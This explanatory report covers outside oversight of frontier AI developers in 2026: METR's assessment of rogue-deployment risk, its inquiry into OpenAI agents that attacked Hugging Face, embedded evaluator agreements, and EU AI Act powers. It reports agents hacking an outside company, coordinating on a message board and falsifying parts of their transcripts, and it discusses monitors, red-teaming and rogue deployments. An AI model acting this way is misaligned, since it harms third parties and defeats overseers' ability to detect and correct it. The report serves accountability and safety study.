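METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of single releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let METR examine the risks from AI agents working inside each company between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

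METR asked each company for access and information. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR about those models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. Some companies also privately reported incidents of misbehaviour to METR. Separately, Anthropic had let a METR researcher spend three weeks inside the company attacking some of its systems for monitoring agents, and METR used those findings too.

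METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR used the approved facts in a single public report covering all four. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the final text. This was an improvement on agreements that had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

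Pooling the results allowed METR to publish facts that a company might not have released about itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A monitor can therefore read the reasoning behind a difficult task. The statement depends on details of model architecture that a company might want to hide from rivals, but it doesn't reveal any one company's design. METR also relied on the four companies' assurances that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible, and pooling these assurances does not make any of them easier to check.

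METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to detect or shut down. In the same report, METR told its supporters that the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access had let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Testing only released models would have given METR less reason for confidence, because the agents included models used inside the companies.

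The companies gave up their veto over the public report but kept other ways to control its contents. Until a company approved the use of any of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then left. METR could still have published on the others. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether another began the process and withdrew.

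A company that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. In the redaction statement at the front of the report, METR says that, apart from the redactions the report notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR made that judgement itself and calls it subjective. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, which METR did not specifically note because it did not think they affected the conclusions enough. Readers cannot learn from the redaction statement how much is missing or which company asked for its removal.

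METR also admits that it softened some judgements to preserve its relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful reviewer might drop such claims anyway, but the report would still be biased towards the companies if METR did not apply the same standard to flattering claims.

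METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. This probably deprived readers of useful information, since a business choosing a supplier, or a regulator deciding where to look first, would want to know whose system was weakest. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants later assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

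### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

On 28 July 2026, METR published its account of what outsiders would need to investigate an AI incident thoroughly. The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident fell outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so no reporting law had forced OpenAI to open its records. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR carried out the inquiry, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail.

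The terms limited the inquiry to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how did OpenAI use them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. In what order did the main events happen?
4. What reasoning did the agents give, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the hacking test that they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

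The first six questions closely matched ones METR had proposed the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The terms left out three other questions from METR's account: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

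OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the final day. In a public presentation, OpenAI had described related activity during training since May and a continuing compromise of its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not check either account because both fell outside the inquiry.

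OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited them back twice because their drafts described serious gaps in the data. The investigators relied mainly on transcripts of the agents' work and entries from a message board the agents had used.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available | How complete the transcripts were |
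|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then about 1.2 million late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | They contained a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | They contained a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board |

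The investigators found the gap during the second visit, when they took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen. It then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity. After OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts, METR took a new sample of 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and identified a likely author for six more.

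Comparing two sets of files can reveal omissions in one of them, unless the company selected both in the same way. OpenAI controlled both sets here, and the investigators could request data but not search its systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

The investigators had no right to the missing transcripts. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data, and offered to continue with what they had if they could clearly describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because reconstructing the full set would take substantial extra time. The next draft warned that the investigators could be missing important events, and OpenAI responded by collecting a more complete set. The prospect of that warning being published may have helped persuade OpenAI, although METR credits OpenAI's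 willingness to share. The extra data changed the report considerably. For example, the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

METR could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a plausible security measure, but it ruled out the reruns that METR considers necessary for a full investigation.

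The three investigators also could not read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of free model use and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis, although about 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The analysis agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR found no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. With more time, the investigators could have checked more by hand, though they probably still could not have read all the data.

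The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR found forthcoming. These conversations helped the investigators learn how OpenAI had assembled the data, which they could not have worked out from the transcripts alone.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but it could redact any other non-public information. Because OpenAI could not hide the seven-question limit or the excluded subjects, readers can judge how much the findings cover. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and when it removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators paraphrased some of the omitted quotations.

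The published redaction statement is nearly the same as the pilot's. According to METR, the investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each redaction. METR uses the statement to report whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe, and it reported no such removal in this case.

Beyond redactions, OpenAI influenced the report through several rounds of comments, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In June, METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR got far more evidence from the August inquiry, but OpenAI's comments also had more effect on how METR presented it. Some of those changes may well have improved the report, but readers have no marked-up draft to judge them by.

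METR was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It writes that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. It considers the inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen that report beforehand or checked its claims.

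Goyal and colleagues attribute concerns about trade secrets and privacy to AI firms. Those concerns could justify paraphrasing the agents' reasoning or withholding details of the main model's training from publication, but they are a weaker reason to prevent investigators from assessing safeguards and remedies in private. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way in August, so its remedies may not have been ready for review, but the company could have agreed to a later inquiry.

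OpenAI did open some of these excluded areas to outside review in a separate engagement, the red-teaming of its monitoring system that METR published in October. Outside reviewers still had not examined the origins of the agents' behaviour in training. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the August inquiry as the only external investigation of the breach.

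## What do the embedded evaluation agreements of autumn 2026 guarantee?

METR's August inquiry gave three outsiders six days at OpenAI. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access closer to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Reuters reports that he also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

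These phrases were open to very different interpretations. An "embedded" evaluator works inside the company, but could stay for any length of time. "Employee-like access" is also unclear, because what employees can see depends on their jobs. And a company could let an evaluator publish every key finding without editorial control while removing most of the evidence for it. The value of the pledges therefore depended on the contracts that followed.

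### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators tried to fill in the details before the companies did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a model works inside the company, long before release. Others depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

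A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising each assessment around a claim. The developer states what it believes about its model's safety, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify the statement, and the public gets a report of the result. This makes it harder for a developer to offer plenty of access that doesn't help answer any particular question. Apollo also said embedding could fail if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings carry little weight when the company decides what to do next. A contract about access can fix the lack of access and resources, but it can't give the findings more weight in the company's decisions.

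Evaluators also published a letter in September that sets out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation.

In October, METR made its own proposals, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. METR's alignment assessment proposal describes how an evaluator might work out the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. For independent experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones quotes METR's standard as, ideally, access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions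 would typically have". This is a much more useful definition of employee-like access than either chief executive's phrase, because it specifies which kind of employee the evaluator's access should match. Such access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

### Three days in October

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The sources were anonymous and did not explain what had changed Anthropic's position.

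Neither company flatly denied the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

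OpenAI's reply concedes less than it may appear to, because a company that decides what is confidential and can remove it does not need to approve the full text. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings pointed out that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need facts that the lab regards as crucial intellectual property.

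### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An evaluator with this access can follow up on a remark or an odd result without first asking the company for a file.

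Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. This is a considerable improvement on June, when METR relied on an informal understanding to keep OpenAI's lawyers from influencing its conclusions.

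Reuters reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of Anthropic's models). UA.News instead says that Anthropic can redact these categories, in which case METR could at least use the redacted information to reach its conclusions. Reuters is probably right, because The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told its employees not to share model architectures with METR, citing a high risk of leaks.

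Excluding customer data and legal advice is fairly easy to defend, but excluding architecture is harder. METR's spring report cited the models' need to write out long reasoning as a reason for reassurance, and whether future models will still need to do so depends on how companies design them. An embedded team that cannot see a model's design would have to infer this from its behaviour, or persuade Anthropic to answer a specific question about it.

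Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. A trial period is a reasonable way to start working with unfamiliar evaluators, but it gives them the weakest protection and a reason not to displease the company that will decide whether to expand their access and rights. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation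 Humane Intelligence, made a similar point to Reuters, saying that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic named it in September, the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty is to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended. In mid-October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Outsiders can therefore learn little so far from Faculty's role about what Anthropic will let a commercial evaluator publish.

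### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its agreement, and the nonprofit research lab Transluce published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fullest account of the terms for METR and Goodfire is in OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length. The table compares the announced terms.

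| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Test four claims about whether models covertly subvert their developers' control | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Analyse the internals of models in training and help fix problems |
| **Duration** | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
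| **Records opened** | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; rollouts with rewards; notes of interventions; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, training and test rollouts, and monitoring records for that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
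| **Limits on records** | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | One run in the first phase | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Not stated |
| **Limits on interviews** | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not stated |
| **Redactions** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
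| **Publication** | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo obtained most of the kinds of records it had said were needed to assess a training run, including notes on interventions. It will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning. If OpenAI supplies enough of these records, Apollo could use them to test, for a single model, the claim that training did not reward deception.

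METR's first phase has a narrow subject, but within it METR will set its own priorities, choose its searches and experiments, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment envisaged in METR's alignment assessment proposal. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

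Transluce accepted the most serious restriction on publication. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the public won't learn this from its report. Apollo argues for embedding partly because of the danger from models used inside companies, which are the models this restriction covers.

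Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will reach people other than OpenAI's managers. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. This is better than having to settle disputes with its daily contact at the company, though the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

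Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access, it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This will let readers tell whether Transluce overlooked a question or OpenAI stopped it from pursuing it. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

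Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's announced terms are the vaguest of the four. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What Apollo can do with a conversation

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI's employees. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team saw signs of deception during training and kept going. Apollo cannot publish information from that conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the training logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

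The rule has some merit, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a company has a fair interest in preventing one person's remark from being presented as its official position. Apollo can still use the remark as a lead, which may be the remark's main value if the records exist and Apollo has access to them.

Apollo's rule works badly for facts that nobody wrote down. In August, METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI researchers how the company had assembled its transcripts. Under Apollo's rule, they would have needed OpenAI to attest to the answer before publishing it. OpenAI could have refused simply because the answer was embarrassing. Its promise not to suppress unfavourable findings covers redactions and the withholding of data, but Apollo's announced terms do not extend that promise to attestations.

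Apollo's remaining protection is the right to describe these limits in public, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can explain how they affect both its own conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If strong evidence that a model is safe is removed from the report after Apollo has seen it, Apollo's conclusion is as sound as before, but readers have to take it on trust. The conclusion itself is weaker if OpenAI never showed Apollo the evidence or refused to confirm what an employee said.

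Apollo used this right before its final report. By 4 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, had said publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

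An OpenAI technical employee known as Roon replied that this part was the full training run of the company's next frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a brief news item in Arabic. One outlet's report of an employee's reply is weak evidence of OpenAI's position. If Roon is right, Apollo may have enough to judge whether that run rewarded subversion. The newest model is also a sensible choice for a first pilot. Apollo would still have trouble with its claim about internal use, because OpenAI's agents ran on different models in the past.

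Apollo's agreement with OpenAI did not settle a basic disagreement about scope, which continued after the work began. The terms limit Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods, so it has no general right to look further when a result points to another model. The agreement did secure Apollo's freedom to complain about these limits while OpenAI still had time to respond.

### The case against the agreements, and the companies' reply

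Three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge of continued, employee-like access. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly, Boise State Public Radio reports. Balesni said he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, but nobody had a good answer.

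OpenAI had fired all three. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had violated policies for handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It suspected them of leaking details of model architecture to an outside safety researcher. They dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their grievance against OpenAI is a reason to check their claims against the published terms. Those terms support them on the main point, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

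Employees who have seen colleagues fired over contact with an outsider will probably also hesitate to volunteer awkward information to Apollo. They also have no private way to reach Apollo, which must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with unapproved staff. METR's request for private interviews and the letter's demand for protection from retaliation address this problem.

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Chat messages often show what people thought before anyone wrote an official memo. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be a more important gap. By the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI's programme therefore mostly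 evaluates its models and tests, and does little to audit the company. METR's work at Anthropic also covers the company's practices.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) Different terms make sense for different tasks, since Goodfire does not need the same files as Transluce, but they make it hard for an assessor to tell whether it got a poor deal. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, considered METR's scope extremely narrow but called the projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

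The companies risk leaks because an embedded evaluator may later work with a competitor. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. But staff may speak less freely with a company observer in the room. And if the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and the public would lose an evaluator able to compare them.

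OpenAI also says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says that OpenAI is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. Nobody has settled the standards, but by November OpenAI could have adopted much of what METR, Apollo and the letter's signatories had proposed. Anthropic, which faces the same competitors and the same risk of leaks, had granted broader access a month earlier. Its arrangement is too new to show whether broad access leads to leaks, but it weakens the argument that a developer could not reasonably offer more.

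### Who still holds the five permissions

Both companies kept the first two permissions. No law required them to accept an assessment, though their public pledges made refusing harder, and both chose their evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose the evaluator it finds most agreeable. In this case, both companies chose METR, which had already published disagreements with each of them.

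The companies differ sharply on scope and on access to individual records and staff. Anthropic has let METR examine its risks, incidents and practices with roughly the tools an internal team would have, except in the excluded categories. OpenAI has confined each assessor to a particular task and still decides which further records to open and which employees may talk. Even METR can set priorities only within a single training run.

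Evaluators gained most in their freedom to publish. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. OpenAI promised Apollo that it would not request redactions just because a finding was unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. In early October, Reuters' sources described a right for the companies to approve whole reports. Neither company now claims that right, except with newer evaluators. OpenAI can still remove supporting evidence, and it can keep results about its internal models out of Transluce's report.

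None of these rights is permanent. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027, and OpenAI has said it intends to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks, which would include broader access and information on how test results influence release decisions. The two sides have not finalised the details, so if Transluce criticises OpenAI harshly in its first report, it will then be negotiating the next agreement with OpenAI.

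## Which records can a government compel a developer to open, and which must it ask for?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine an AI developer that refuses to supply documents or open a model for testing. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires outside audits of AI developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. The American and British AI institutes have tested OpenAI's systems only because the company agreed.

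A legal power to see records can be weaker than it sounds. The law may leave out the most important records, or set a fine so small that a developer would rather pay it than comply. Officials may also see many records and publish almost nothing from them.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely. Elbadil explains that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content. The developer must also prepare technical documentation, though some open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from parts of this duty. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents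 and protect the model from cyberattack. Developers have longer to comply for models that went on the market before August 2025.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the documents that developers draw up to meet their legal duties, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't need an incident or a suspicion of wrongdoing before it asks, but it must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is false or incomplete.

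The European Commission's *Article 92* power extends to the model itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. The wording of Article 92 does not require the Office to wait for an unsatisfactory answer to a request for documents before investigating a systemic risk, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as a sequence of escalating steps.

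Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the connections through which software queries a model, but otherwise leaves the depth of access open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules on 20 July. The Commission can require access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. This access resembles the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels.

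The rules also let the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, provided this suits the purpose of the evaluation. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluators' use of the model, because such logs could reveal the evaluators' private test questions, which the developer could then train on.

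The Commission chooses the outside experts, usually through an open call or from a standing list, and can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or skill, but cannot veto the appointment. When judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the evaluators who know these companies best, such as METR and Apollo, which both reached agreements with OpenAI in November. The Commission could still appoint either organisation, because it only has to consider such contracts.

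Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process could take a long time. In urgent cases, however, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

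### Do these powers reach training logs and test transcripts?

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions training logs or evaluation transcripts. The Commission could still make a fairly strong case that it needs the full transcripts to assess compliance, because the developer of a model with systemic risk has a legal duty to test it, and a table of scores can't show whether the tests were any good.

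The Commission would have more trouble obtaining rollouts, reward signals and notes of interventions. The duties on testing and risk don't specify how a developer must train a model, so the Commission would have to connect the training records to one of those duties. If a developer claimed in its risk assessment that training did not reward deception, the Commission could ask for the records behind the claim. If the assessment didn't discuss training, the developer could reply that no legal duty depends on those records, and the Commission would then have to argue that an adequate assessment would have examined them.

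Article 92 has a different limit, because it provides access to "the general-purpose AI model". Weights and source code clearly fall within this, but a log of what happened during training is not part of the model in any ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether an earlier checkpoint counts as the same model. The promise of employee-level access in the July rules may help the Commission, since an engineer who works on a model can often open its training logs. A developer could answer that the phrase concerns how deeply the Commission may look into a model, and does not entitle it to every file an employee can read. If the Commission fined a developer for refusing access on that basis, the Court of Justice could settle the point.

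The table applies the wording of the European powers and the Illinois law to the main kinds of record. A developer could contest any entry marked "probably" or "unclear".

| Record | EU request for information | EU evaluation of a model | Illinois audit from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test results and full transcripts** | Probably, if the model has systemic risk | Unclear, but the Commission can run its own tests | Yes, if the auditor needs them to check compliance |
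| **Reward signals, rollouts and notes of interventions** | Only if the Commission can connect them to a legal duty | Unclear | Probably only if the developer's safety policy makes commitments about training |
| **Earlier checkpoints** | Unclear | Unclear | Probably only if the safety policy covers them |
| **Weights and source code** | Unclear | Yes | Only if the auditor needs them to check compliance |
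| **Decision memos and board minutes** | Probably, if they show how the developer met a duty | Probably not | Probably, because the auditor must assess internal controls |

A power to demand records is also useless if the developer no longer has them. Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission order a developer to preserve its training logs. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told its outside investigators that reconstructing a full set of transcripts would take substantial extra time, even though the events were only weeks old. A regulator that asks about a training run from the previous year could find much larger gaps in the records.

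It is also unclear whether the Commission could evaluate a model that a company uses internally and never sells. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI is plainly a provider because of the models it sells, but that doesn't settle the question for its unreleased models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Elbadil. This supports examining a model's development before its release, but it offers less support for inspecting a model that the company never intends to release. Some of the risks that Apollo wants embedded evaluators to examine come from such models.

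### A stronger power, for products

The AI Office has a more intrusive power over some AI systems (products, such as chatbots, that run on a model). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, put the Office in sole charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. One example would be a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model.

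For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives officials powers similar to a competition inspector's. They can enter business premises, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations, and seal rooms and files during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must obtain it first. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, a power it doesn't have under Articles 91 and 92.

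These powers are a fairly poor substitute for a right to inspect training records. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. They can examine data on any medium and carry out remote inspections, so where the servers are may matter less than where the offices are. But the inspection has to concern the product. An investigation of a chatbot could turn up evidence about how its model was trained, and Article 75a allows the Office to use that evidence for the purposes of the AI Act, which might include a case about the model. The developer would probably object that the Office had used a product inspection to avoid the limits of Articles 91 and 92.

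### The first requests, and what the Code adds

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he was well placed to know. 29 August was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

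One set of requests concerned safety and security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. According to Mondaq, Virkkunen confirmed that these requests went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties.

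The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company has no duty to answer a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 makes no such exception for requests about models. It requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Mondaq therefore calls the August requests legally binding, which is the better reading of the text despite their title.

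The public has learned little from the answers so far. The Commission has not named the recipients, and in mid-October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Elbadil. A request doesn't establish that a company has broken the law. The Commission can already demand answers, but it is still preparing to check them through its own tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and that it said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

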